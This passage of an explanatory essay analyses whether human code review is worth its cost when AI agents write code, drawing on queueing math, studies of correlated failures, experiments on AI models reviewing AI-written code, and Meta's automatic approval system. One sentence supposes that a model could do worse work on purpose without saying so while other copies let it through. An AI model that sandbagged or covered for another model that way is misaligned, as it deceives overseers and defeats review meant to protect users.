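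Suppose the team instead has ten reviewers, who each receive 100 changes a month and spend half an hour on each. If the changes are of average size, each reviewer reads about 580 lines an hour, nearly four times Fagan's rate. Each reviewer sets aside 60 hours a month for reviewing, which is enough for 120 changes and more than four times as long as the average Google developer spent reviewing in 2018.

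A simple queue shows how long a change waits. If changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, and a reviewer can handle μ of them in the same period, the reviewer's utilisation is λ/μ, the share of reviewing time that the arriving changes take up. When review times also vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, the average time from submission to approval is

1 / (μ − λ)

The two rates are per month, so the answer is in months. With 20 working days in a month and μ at 120, the times are:

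| Changes per reviewer per month | Utilisation | Average time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | one-third of a working day |
| 100 | 83% | 1 working day |
| 110 | 92% | 2 working days |
| 115 | 96% | 4 working days |
| 119 | 99% | 20 working days |
| 120 or more | 100% or more | grows without limit |

The first 40 extra changes add about five hours to the average wait, while the last four up to 119 add more than three working weeks. A reviewer who is busy nearly all the time can't catch up after a burst of changes or one long review. Sharing a queue would shorten the waits, but the ten reviewers together still couldn't handle more than 1,200 changes a month.

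If AI agents doubled the team's output to 2,000 changes a month, each reviewer would receive 200 and approve at most 120, so the backlog would grow by 80 changes per reviewer every month. To keep the average wait at one day, the team could double the number of reviewers, or its ten current reviewers could each raise their pace to 220 changes a month in the same 60 hours. At that pace, they would have about 16 minutes per change and read roughly 1,050 lines an hour, seven times Fagan's rate.

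Skimming is the easiest choice because nobody has to approve a budget or explain a delay. It also reduces attention unevenly. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) describes an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which reviewers were less likely to notice bugs in files that appeared lower in the list. A fault in the last file of a long change may get hardly any scrutiny.

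The company that He and colleagues studied had 50% more reviewers, and they approved more changes without comment. Changes that received written comments also waited longer. Before the increase, one in ten of these took more than about 63 hours from the first edit to completion. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered only because a growing share of changes bypassed careful human review.

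*Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) also describes AI producing code faster than people can check it. The column draws on seven practitioners' posts and one academic paper, and offers no measurements. Its advice includes asking AI for small, well-defined pieces of work, which should reduce the reading, and setting a fixed amount of time for review. But if the number of changes keeps growing, reviewers with a fixed amount of time must either skim or fall behind.

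A rule that a person must approve every change has the same weakness. It can guarantee an approval, but how well the reviewer reads the change depends on whether they have time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based partly on interviews with 24 developers who do a lot of reviewing, notes that guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating system project require human review of every change.

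### Whether rare faults are harder to notice

Even reviewers who have enough time may miss a larger share of faults as the code gets better. Psychologists have found this pattern, called the prevalence effect, in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of baggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When one picture in 100 contained a tool, they missed 30%.

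People who rarely find a target tend to stop looking sooner. They may also demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or pay less attention to the features that identify it. Experience doesn't seem to prevent this, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

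The effect can be large at the fault rates that matter for software. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the hypothetical team, 0.5% of the changes reviewers see are faulty. If the team's automated checks caught 98% of faults instead of 90%, that share would fall to 0.1%.

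Better code may make human reviewers less effective, but this is only an inference, because no published study of code review seems to have varied the share of faulty changes and counted how many faults people missed. Reading code takes minutes and requires reasoning, while searching a picture takes seconds. Reviewers also find many other things to comment on, such as confusing names, and this might keep them alert or use up their attention.

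If the effect carries over, the accounting rule overstates reviewers' contribution. Under the rule, a reviewer who catches half the faults adds 0.3 nines however rare the faults become. But the actual contribution would shrink as the automated checks improved, which would strengthen Monperrus's argument that the benefit of mandatory review is declining.

Even then, large improvements in the automated checks would be worthwhile. Suppose the hypothetical team's reviewer catches 80% of the five faults that arrive each month, so one gets through. If better checks let only 2.5 faults a month reach the reviewer, the reviewer could catch as few as 60% of them without leaving the team worse off. If only one fault a month reached the reviewer, the team would meet its target even if the reviewer caught nothing.

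### Planting faults to measure reviewers

The prevalence effect is hard to remove. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at. Requiring a minimum review time for each change may therefore achieve little. The evidence is mixed on whether a second searcher helps.

Adding targets on purpose has worked better. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T, and showed the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the real targets and raised hardly any false alarms. Airports in many countries similarly project images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags to train and monitor screeners.

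A software team could plant known faults among its changes in the same way. Reviewers would then encounter faults more often, and the team could measure the share they catch, which the accounting rule requires and almost no team knows. If reviewers catch about 80% of planted faults, the team needs to plant about 60 to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. At five real faults a month, collecting 60 would take a year, and the team would learn only about those that somebody eventually noticed.

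Planting 60 faulty changes in a month would raise the proportion of reviewed changes that are faulty from 0.5% to about 6%. It would also give each of the ten reviewers six more changes to read. According to the queue formula, this would lengthen the average time to approval from one working day to about 1.4. The team would need a reliable way to stop the planted changes from shipping.

The planted faults also have to resemble the real ones. In a later experiment, students looked for two different letters, and the extra displays mainly helped them find the letter that appeared more often in those displays. A team that planted only simple slips, such as reversed comparisons, might make its reviewers better at spotting those slips without learning how often they notice that an agent has misunderstood the request.

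## Whether successive checks miss the same faults

Planting faults can also overstate a reviewer's ability. A team that plants faults at random measures the share a reviewer catches in general. But the real faults that reach the reviewer are the ones the automated checks missed, and these may be harder for anyone to find. The hypothetical team has so far assumed that they are no harder, so it expects its reviewer to find four of the five faults that arrive each month.

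Suppose the reviewer still catches 80% of all faults but only 40% of those the automated checks missed. The reviewer then finds two of the five, and three ship. The escape rate is 0.3%, three times the target, and review has added 0.2 nines instead of 0.7. The accounting rule overstates the gain because the team measured the reviewer's detection rate on all faults and applied it to those the automated checks missed.

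### Why some faults get past every check

Successive checks can miss the same faults without influencing each other if some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose 5 of the team's 50 monthly faults are hard to find.

| | Faults written | Still there after automated checks | Still there after the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard faults | 5 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Easy faults | 45 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| All faults | 50 | 5 | 3 |

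The reviewer misses 80% of hard faults and 13% of easy ones, which averages 20% across all 50 faults. But the automated checks remove nearly all the easy faults, so 70% of the faults that reach the reviewer are hard.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics for programs instead of checks. Engineers at the time hoped to build very reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program and running all the versions together. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the difficulty of an input is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Even if two teams never communicate, and their programs fail independently on any given input, the chance that both fail on a random input is

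(mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the answer if the programs fail independently. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

The variance in failure probability across inputs can matter much more than the mean. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini give an example in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) in which the average program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.003% of inputs, but they fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times as often, because all the failures occur on the same 1% of inputs.

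Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that an input may be hard for one team and easy for the other. The chance that both fail becomes

(mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both teams. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one team tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if failures were independent. For the hypothetical team's two checks, with faults in place of inputs, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.06, so 6% of the faults get past both checks.

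Negative covariance is hard to arrange between programs. According to *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), experimental evidence for deliberately diverse programs is scarce. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) argue in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that negative covariance may be easier to arrange between checks. They used data from an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 tested the running program. The researchers used the share of students who missed each fault to estimate what two successive checks would miss.

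| Two checks | Faults both would miss if independent | Faults both would miss, from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, then reading again | 18.1% | 24.4% |
| Testing, then testing again | 23.3% | 30.6% |
| Reading, then testing | 20.6% | 18.9% |

Repeating the same kind of check missed more faults than it would have if the checks were independent, as the theory predicts whenever some faults are harder to find than others. Combining testing with reading missed slightly fewer than independence would predict. Testing caught 52% of faults overall but would have caught 56% of those the readers missed, the reverse of the hypothetical team's problem. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers. The advantage came entirely from one of the two programs. In the other, the combination did slightly worse than independence would predict, but one check of each kind still caught more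 faults than two of the same kind.

Littlewood and colleagues also proved, more generally, that if a team has no reason to prefer either of two checks, whether each is used once or twice, using one of each removes more unreliability than using either twice. This favours spreading a fixed budget over several kinds of check.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write a missile-defence program from the same specification, without communicating. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. The average version failed on about seven inputs in 10,000, and versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

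Knight and Leveson calculated that the average trio of versions, deciding by majority vote, would still be about ten times as reliable as the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the trio would have been nearly 500 times as reliable, based on a failure probability of 3q², where q is the failure probability of a single version. Some trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

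Defenders of the method objected that the programmers were students and the program was small, so professional teams with stricter procedures might have done better. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption that versions fail independently, not whether several versions are better than one. Their reply seems fair. Professional teams might have made fewer mistakes, but they too would have found some inputs harder than others, and Butler and Finelli report that later experiments also found more joint failures than independence would predict.

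Experiments of this kind can reveal dependent failures but can't establish independence when failure rates are very low. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. Suppose the true rate is once in ten million hours. Engineers who tested the system for 100 years would most likely never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and overstate the system's reliability by about 2.5 nines.

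A team that reviews code has an easier problem, because it can plant faults and count how many get past both checks. With a fault rate as written of 5% and a target of three nines, the checks together may miss no more than 2% of faults. By the 3/p rule, the team can be 95% confident of this if at least one check catches each of 150 planted faults. Five nines would require 15,000 realistic planted faults, so for the strictest targets the team would again have to assume that the checks miss faults independently.

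### AI models reviewing AI-written code

If a second AI could catch the first one's mistakes, a team wouldn't need a person to do it. Cuadron and Gupta tested this idea with code from their benchmark of long chains of work. They took 109 wrong implementations by each of ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one. Reviewers could write and run their own tests before accepting the code, rejecting it or abstaining.

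An agent had submitted each of the wrong implementations as finished, nearly always after running tests. The experiment therefore comes close to measuring the share of faults a reviewer catches after an earlier check has missed them, which is the figure the accounting rule requires.

The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

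Detection rates alone would make the strict reviewers look useful, since GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of the wrong code. But it also rejected 58% of the correct code. Youden's J takes account of both:

J = share of wrong code rejected − share of correct code rejected

J is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that rejects changes at random, however many it rejects. None of the ten models scored above 0.15. The last column of the table applies four models' results to the hypothetical team, whose reviewer sees five faulty changes among 1,000.

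| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J | Rejections for each fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 0.15 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 0.08 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 0.04 | 184 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 0.01 | 196 |

GPT-6 Astra would reject 584 changes a month, three of them faulty, which is hardly better than the one fault per 200 rejections that random rejection would find. Someone would still have to detect which three were faulty. Claude Opus 5.5 would reject 79 changes and find about one of the five faults, and repairing that fault would add 0.1 nines. Approval by Opus 5.5 reduces the odds that a change is faulty by only about a sixth.

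Some of the code counted as wrong may have met its specification, because the benchmark's hidden tests sometimes required more than the specification did. That would lower the scores somewhat, but it can't explain why they are so close to zero. Each review was also limited to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time. Cuadron and Gupta tested general-purpose models rather than the review tools that AI companies build for this job, which may do better.

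AI reviewers seem better at finding security flaws. Monperrus cites reports that recent models find more vulnerabilities than traditional code scanners, which is consistent with the many faults Claude found in Anthropic's verification project. One likely reason is that a reviewer can often confirm a security flaw by making the attack work. It is harder to confirm that a feature does what somebody wanted, because the reviewer has to know what they wanted.

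### Mistakes that models share

AI reviewers may also miss faults because they make the same mistakes as the author. The three OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. However, the OpenAI models also accepted more of their own correct code than of other models', by nearly as large a margin. Using another company's model as the reviewer therefore affects how many changes are rejected much more than how well the review tells right from wrong.

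The reviewers ran their own tests in nearly every review, but those tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs. In another trial, Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the specification alone. Correct human-written code passed all of a model's tests in only 30% to 56% of cases. Some of those tests may have failed the code over details that the specification left open, but a model that misreads a request can easily write a test that expects the wrong answer.

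*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI, using the original specification and 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

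Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so a program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many instead found the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger if the points are nearly in a line. Using different programming languages didn't prevent this. Ron and colleagues could compare the failures of 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. An agent that made this mistake would probably also use the wrong circle to calculate the expected answers in its tests, so the tests would pass.

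### Whether more AI reviewers help

Monperrus proposes an ensemble of agents to stop AI reviewers from silently approving bad code. The agents may use different models and prompts, and all of them must agree before a change ships.

Requiring every reviewer to approve a change catches more faults but also rejects more sound changes. If the hypothetical team had several reviewers as good as Claude Opus 5.5 whose errors were all independent, it would need seven of them to catch 80% of the remaining faults, and together they would also reject 43% of the sound changes. If Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 made independent errors and both had to approve, they would catch 58% of the faults and reject 46% of the sound changes. Their joint J would be 0.12, lower than that of Opus 5.5 alone.

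Real reviewers wouldn't be independent, so these estimates are optimistic. Studies that combine programs' outputs by voting give some idea of how much dependence reduces the benefit. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Voting among five solutions raised the average share of problems fully solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all the solutions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

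The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt. A team that runs one model five times with different instructions should therefore expect little from the other four runs. Nogueira and colleagues inspected the faulty code by hand and found that solutions that failed different tests often shared an underlying mistake. Test results may therefore understate how many mistakes the models share.

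Ron, Monperrus and colleagues found more encouraging results for ensembles. They tried every group of three from their 48 programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a voting trio. More than two-thirds of the trios never failed. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no trio failed more than 419 times.

That is an improvement of about half a nine, but if the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once. The trios that failed averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum, which suggests that nearly all of them came from one shared mistake. Voting removed faults that only one program had, but not faults that two of the three shared. Similarly, an ensemble of reviewers would probably protect a team from one model's unusual lapse, but not from a misunderstanding common to all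 the models.

Some shared errors may be deliberate. A model could do worse work on purpose without saying so, and other copies of it might let that work through.

### What a person adds

In older studies, informal human review usually caught about a quarter of faults, roughly the same share as Claude Opus 5.5 caught in the review experiment. The case for adding a person therefore depends more on whether they catch faults the model misses than on whether they catch a larger share.

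Suppose the team uses Opus 5.5, which catches 23% of the remaining faults, and a person who catches 25%. Together they catch 25% if the person finds everything the AI does, 42% if their detections are independent, and 48% if they never catch the same fault. The person therefore adds between 2 and 25 percentage points, depending on the overlap. All three totals fall short of the 80% that the team's target requires. A team can measure the overlap by planting faults that have already passed its automated checks and recording which ones the AI and the person each find.

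People's mistakes may also resemble AI's more than they seem to. According to Ron and colleagues, the faults that Knight and Leveson's students shared in 1986 were mostly in the geometry, where coding agents also went wrong forty years later. Models learn from code and explanations that people wrote, and some problems are hard for anyone. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the covariance is probably smaller between a human reviewer and an AI author than between two AIs, but it may well be positive.

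A better reason to involve people is that they know what the software is for. Besides the circle mistake, Ron and colleagues found that the missile-defence specification was unclear about how to measure an angle. Two mathematically equivalent readings gave different answers in borderline cases because the program rounds numbers. Some agents chose one reading and the researchers' reference program used the other. A human or AI reviewer with only the specification could not have known which was right, but whoever wrote the specification could have answered immediately.

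The exception Monperrus makes for requirements that no agent has been given may be larger than he suggests, because people leave a lot out of ordinary requests and often don't notice until they see the result. Cuadron and Gupta likewise conclude that only the person who wrote a request can judge whether the work satisfies it.

Only certain people have this knowledge. A colleague who has read only the ticket and the code has little more information than an AI reviewer with the same documents, and probably less time. The person who asked for the change can often see that it is wrong by trying it, without reading any code, as the healthcare operator did with her agents' work. Trying the change wouldn't reveal a backup that can't be restored or a fault that appears only on 29 February, so the team would still need other checks for such faults.

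## Calculating when human review is worth its cost

Human review may catch faults that other checks miss but still cost more than the damage it prevents. It may also catch too few faults to meet the reliability target, so a team needs to check both the cost of review and its effect on reliability.

### The cost test

Let r be the remaining fault rate, the share of changes that still contain a fault when they reach the reviewer. Let d be the reviewer's detection rate for those particular faults, L the average cost of a fault that escapes, and c the cost of one review. Reviewing a change is worthwhile if

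r × d × L > c

The hypothetical team's remaining fault rate is 0.5%. Suppose its reviewer catches half of those faults and spends half an hour on each change, at $100 an hour. The break-even cost of a failure is then

L = c / (r × d) = $50 / (0.005 × 0.5) = $20,000

In other words, the team pays $50,000 a month for 1,000 reviews and prevents 2.5 faults.

The average cost of a fault can be far higher than the cost of a typical one. Suppose 99 faults in 100 cost $500 each and the other costs $2 million. The average is $20,495, which is just enough to justify the review. But an expensive fault reaches the reviewer only about once in 20 months, so a team that looked back over a year without one could easily conclude that review costs 40 times as much as it saves.

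The cost of a review should include the delay it causes and the time authors spend answering mistaken objections. The team can subtract the value of anything useful that colleagues learn from reviewing.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

The quality expert W. Edwards Deming applied the same reasoning to factories in his book *Out of the Crisis* (1986). As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains, his rule depends on the share of incoming parts that are defective (p), the cost of inspecting one part (k₁) and the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part (k₂). A manufacturer should inspect every part if

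p > k₁ / k₂

and otherwise inspect none. Sampling a fixed fraction of the parts never costs least, because every part is equally likely to be defective. If inspecting one part saves money on average, inspecting all of them saves more.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30 and repairing a television cost $30, so testing would pay only if more than 1% of the circuits were defective. Only 0.015% were, so the company wasted nearly $18 per television by testing all 60 of its circuits. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. The break-even error rate was 0.05%, and 0.1% of transactions contained mistakes, so the store should have checked them all.

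Deming's rule assumes that the manufacturer tests the finished product before shipping it, that a defective part always makes the product fail and a sound part never does, and that replacement parts are available. It also assumes that inspectors catch every defective part and that the defect rate is stable. Even a company that has stopped routine inspection must inspect enough parts to know that the rate hasn't changed, according to SPC for Excel.

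No final test stops every software fault, so the cost of a fault includes the harm it does to users. Baudin (2017) gives a version of the rule that suits software better because it uses the cost of accepting a defective item instead of the repair cost. The cost test also uses the cost of accepting a defect, and it adds the detection rate because reviewers miss faults. Baudin also describes a policy of accepting parts from trusted suppliers without inspection and inspecting everything from new suppliers until they improve. A team could treat a new coding model like a new supplier and review all of its code until the quality improves.

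### Chow's rule for passing a case to a person

Some code changes are riskier than others, so the all-or-none conclusion doesn't apply to them. A rule from pattern recognition decides case by case. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow considered programs that sort inputs into categories, such as letters of the alphabet, and may decline to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* states the rule in modern terms: the program should abstain when the expected cost of a mistake on that case is greater than the cost of abstaining.

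Shipping a change without review costs r × L on average, where r is the probability that the change contains a fault. Reviewing it costs c, plus an average of (1 − d) × r × L for faults the reviewer misses. Review is cheaper when r × d × L exceeds c, which is the cost test applied to a single change. If a failure costs $20,000, the hypothetical team should review any change with more than a 0.5% chance of containing a fault.

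Chow's rule assumes that these probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. A team could similarly set a lower threshold for parts of its codebase where it tends to underestimate the risk.

Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when an AI system recognises that its reasoning is unsupported and refers the case to a person. Chow's rule also assigns a penalty to each referral, so an agent's referrals may not be worth reviewing if too many of them are sound changes.

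### The target test

Review can meet a target by itself only if the nines it adds cover the gap between the remaining fault rate and the target escape rate t:

−log₁₀(1 − d) ≥ log₁₀(r / t)

A reviewer who catches half the faults adds only 0.3 of the 0.7 nines that the hypothetical team is missing, which leaves the escape rate at 0.25% instead of the target 0.1%. The formula doesn't include the cost of review, so the team would miss its target even if review were free.

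If review is worth its cost but leaves the software 0.4 nines short of the target, the team should keep it and close the gap another way, for example by adding a check that catches 60% of the faults the reviewer misses.

If review would meet the target but cost more than it saves, that suggests the team has misjudged something. Suppose a reviewer who caught 80% of the faults would meet the target. At $50 a change, the review would be worth its cost if an escaped fault cost at least $12,500. If the team estimates that cost at $2,000, either its target is too strict or its estimate omits something, such as a penalty in a customer's contract.

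### Reading only the riskiest changes

A risk score ranks changes by how likely they are to cause problems. Suppose the riskiest 20% of the team's changes contain 80% of the remaining faults, and the reviewer catches half the faults in the changes they read.

| Changes | Number a month | Faulty | Cost of reading them | Faults caught | Cost per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 20% | 200 | 4 | $10,000 | 2 | $5,000 |
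| The rest | 800 | 1 | $40,000 | 0.5 | $80,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 5 | $50,000 | 2.5 | $20,000 |

Reviewing only the riskiest fifth of changes lowers the escape rate to 0.3%, compared with 0.25% for reviewing all of them. The team gets four-fifths of the benefit for a fifth of the work. This is the cheapest policy if an escaped fault costs between $5,000 and $80,000. Above $80,000, reviewing the other 800 changes is also worth the cost.

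Selective review may also help reviewers concentrate. One in 50 of the changes they read would be faulty instead of one in 200, and people miss a smaller share of the targets they search for when those targets are more common.

The limitation is that nobody reads the other changes. If the score flags a share s of the faults, the escape rate is

r × (1 − s × d)

With s at 80%, even a perfect reviewer would leave one fault a month, which only just meets the team's target. To meet a stricter target, the team would need a better score or another check on the changes that nobody reads.

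### How well risk scores work

The easiest score to obtain would be the coding agent's own confidence in its work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The models attempted each task five times and rated their confidence after finishing.

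Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that their success rate on tasks they were 80% sure about was closer to 80%. Selective review depends on a different ability, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. A model with good discrimination gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. An agent that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every change is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help reviewers choose which changes to read. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

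Neither benchmark tests programming, and stronger models have since appeared, so this is only moderate evidence against relying on a coding agent's confidence. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when nobody approves its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a good assistant yet unfit to work alone.

Scores based on the change itself have done better. Meta developed one to decide which changes to hold back at weekends and during busy periods such as Black Friday. Abreu, Murali and colleagues measured how many severe incidents it would have prevented in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024). Holding back a random 10% of changes would prevent about 10% of incidents. Holding back the 10% scored riskiest by a simple statistical model, which used facts such as the number of files changed and the author's experience, would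 have prevented 28%. With a language model trained on Meta's past changes, the figure was 42%.

In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) report a much better result for Amazon's Prime Video, where about 5% of changes cause an incident. They used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to measure features of each change, such as the code's complexity, and fed these into a conventional machine-learning model. The model caught 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of the changes it flagged were risky, so it flagged only about 4% of all changes. When the researchers instead gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 each change and asked whether it was risky, it caught nearly as many risky changes but flagged about 25% of all changes.

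The table's last column applies these results to the hypothetical team, assuming its faults are as predictable as the companies' incidents.

| Risk score | Changes flagged | Incidents caught | Team's escape rate if a reviewer catches half the flagged faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's language model | 5% | 26% | 0.43% |
| Meta's language model | 10% | 42% | 0.39% |
| Meta's language model | 50% | 89% | 0.28% |
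| Prime Video's model | 4% | 79% | 0.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked directly | 25% | 78% | 0.31% |

The Prime Video result may not hold up in practice. The data included only 149 risky changes, and the tests mixed older and newer changes, so the model could learn from changes made after those it was evaluating. Amazon also hadn't yet tried the model on live releases. Meta's figures are probably a safer guide, and they imply that the team would have to read far more than a fifth of its changes to find 80% of the faults.

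Kurup and colleagues also found that the size of a change is a poor measure of its risk. A model that used only size caught 61% of the risky changes, and nearly half of its warnings were false alarms. A model that used only the structure of the code caught 78%, with about 15% false alarms. A team that selects changes for review only by size therefore wastes some of the reviewer's time.

### Meta's automatic approvals

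Companies first used risk scores to avoid blocking every change during important periods. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed technology company that used to stop all changes over the holidays and now manages the risk of each one. Meta has gone further and uses its score to decide which changes need a human reviewer.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. Meta built it after changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. To skip human review, most changes must satisfy fixed rules, have a low risk score and pass review by an AI model. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify, compared with the safest 50% of changes from AI routines with a good record. A routine is a stored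 prompt for one kind of job, such as removing unused code, and it must go 60 days without causing an incident before it qualifies.

RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and released about 332,000 of them. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often. This shows that selective review can work on a large scale, but not that human review of the same changes would have been useless, because Meta chose the safest changes for RADAR. In the 2024 study, the safer half of changes caused about 11% of severe incidents, so selection by risk score could by itself produce an incident rate one-eighth that of the riskier half. To measure what human review adds, Meta could send a random half of the eligible changes to people and compare the results.

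Meta had experts examine the incidents. Adams and colleagues write in a footnote that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", presumably meaning that the experts thought a reviewer would have missed them all. If so, d was close to zero for the faults that escaped, and no failure cost would have justified reading those changes. But the experts were guessing what someone else would have noticed, and they already knew how each incident had turned out.

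### Sampling the changes that nobody reads

A team that relies on a risk score should still read a random sample of the changes the score doesn't flag, for the same reason that Deming wanted occasional inspections. Suppose the reviewer reads 40 of the 800 unflagged changes each month. If one in 800 is faulty and the reviewer catches half of the faulty changes they read, they would find a fault about once in 40 months. After a year without finding one, the team could be 95% confident only that fewer than 1.25% of the unflagged changes were faulty, a limit ten times the true rate.

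The sample is better at revealing that something has broken. If an automated check stopped working and the fault rate among unflagged changes jumped to 5%, the reviewer would find about one fault a month.

To check the score, the team can trace every fault that users report back to the change that introduced it. If the score works as assumed, users will report two faults from flagged changes for every one from unflagged changes. If more than half come from unflagged changes, the score is probably flagging fewer than two-thirds of the faults.

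A random sample is also a bad way to measure a detection rate. In Jarmak's example, a sample of 100 items contains two defects, so missing one changes the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects, missing one would change it by 2.5 points, so planting faults is a better way to measure the rate.

### An internal tool, a payment service and a flight-control function

In the examples below, each team has a remaining fault rate of 0.5% and a reviewer who catches half the faults for $50 a change. The failure costs and the first two targets are invented. The failure cost for the flight-control function is based on the assumptions that losing an airliner costs $1 billion and that one in 1,000 escaped faults causes a crash.

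| | Internal tool | Payment service | Flight-control function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of an escaped fault | $500 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Expected saving from one review | $1.25 | $500 | $2,500 |
| Worth $50? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Target | 1% of changes faulty | 0.01% of changes faulty | One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours |
| Escape rate with review | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
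| Does review meet the target? | Already met without it | No | Cannot be calculated |

The internal tool doesn't need a reviewer. Reading every change would pay for itself only if the fault rate reached 20% or the cost of a failure reached $20,000. The cost of a failure is more likely than the fault rate to change suddenly, for example if somebody connects the tool to customers' records, so the team should repeat the calculation whenever the tool gains access to something new.

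Review is worth its cost for the payment service, but it isn't enough to meet the reliability target. Even unflagged changes are worth reviewing, since each review saves $125 on average. Meta also keeps people involved in this kind of work by excluding from RADAR any code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on companies' financial reporting. But with review, the escape rate is still 25 times the target, and even a reviewer who caught 90% of faults would leave it at five times the target. The current reviewer would bring the service to its target if better automated checks reduced the fault rate before review from 0.5% to 0.02%. A canary release that caught 96% of the faults the reviewer missed would work equally well, as long as the team could undo the damage from the trial.

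For the flight-control function, the cost test depends almost entirely on the chance that a fault causes a crash, which nobody can estimate well. If that chance were one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, a review would save only $25 on average and fail the test. The target test doesn't work either, because reading code doesn't show how often the software will fail per flight hour. The amount of checking instead depends on the software's DO-178C level. The software may qualify for a lower level if a simple, separate backup can keep the aircraft safe when it fails.
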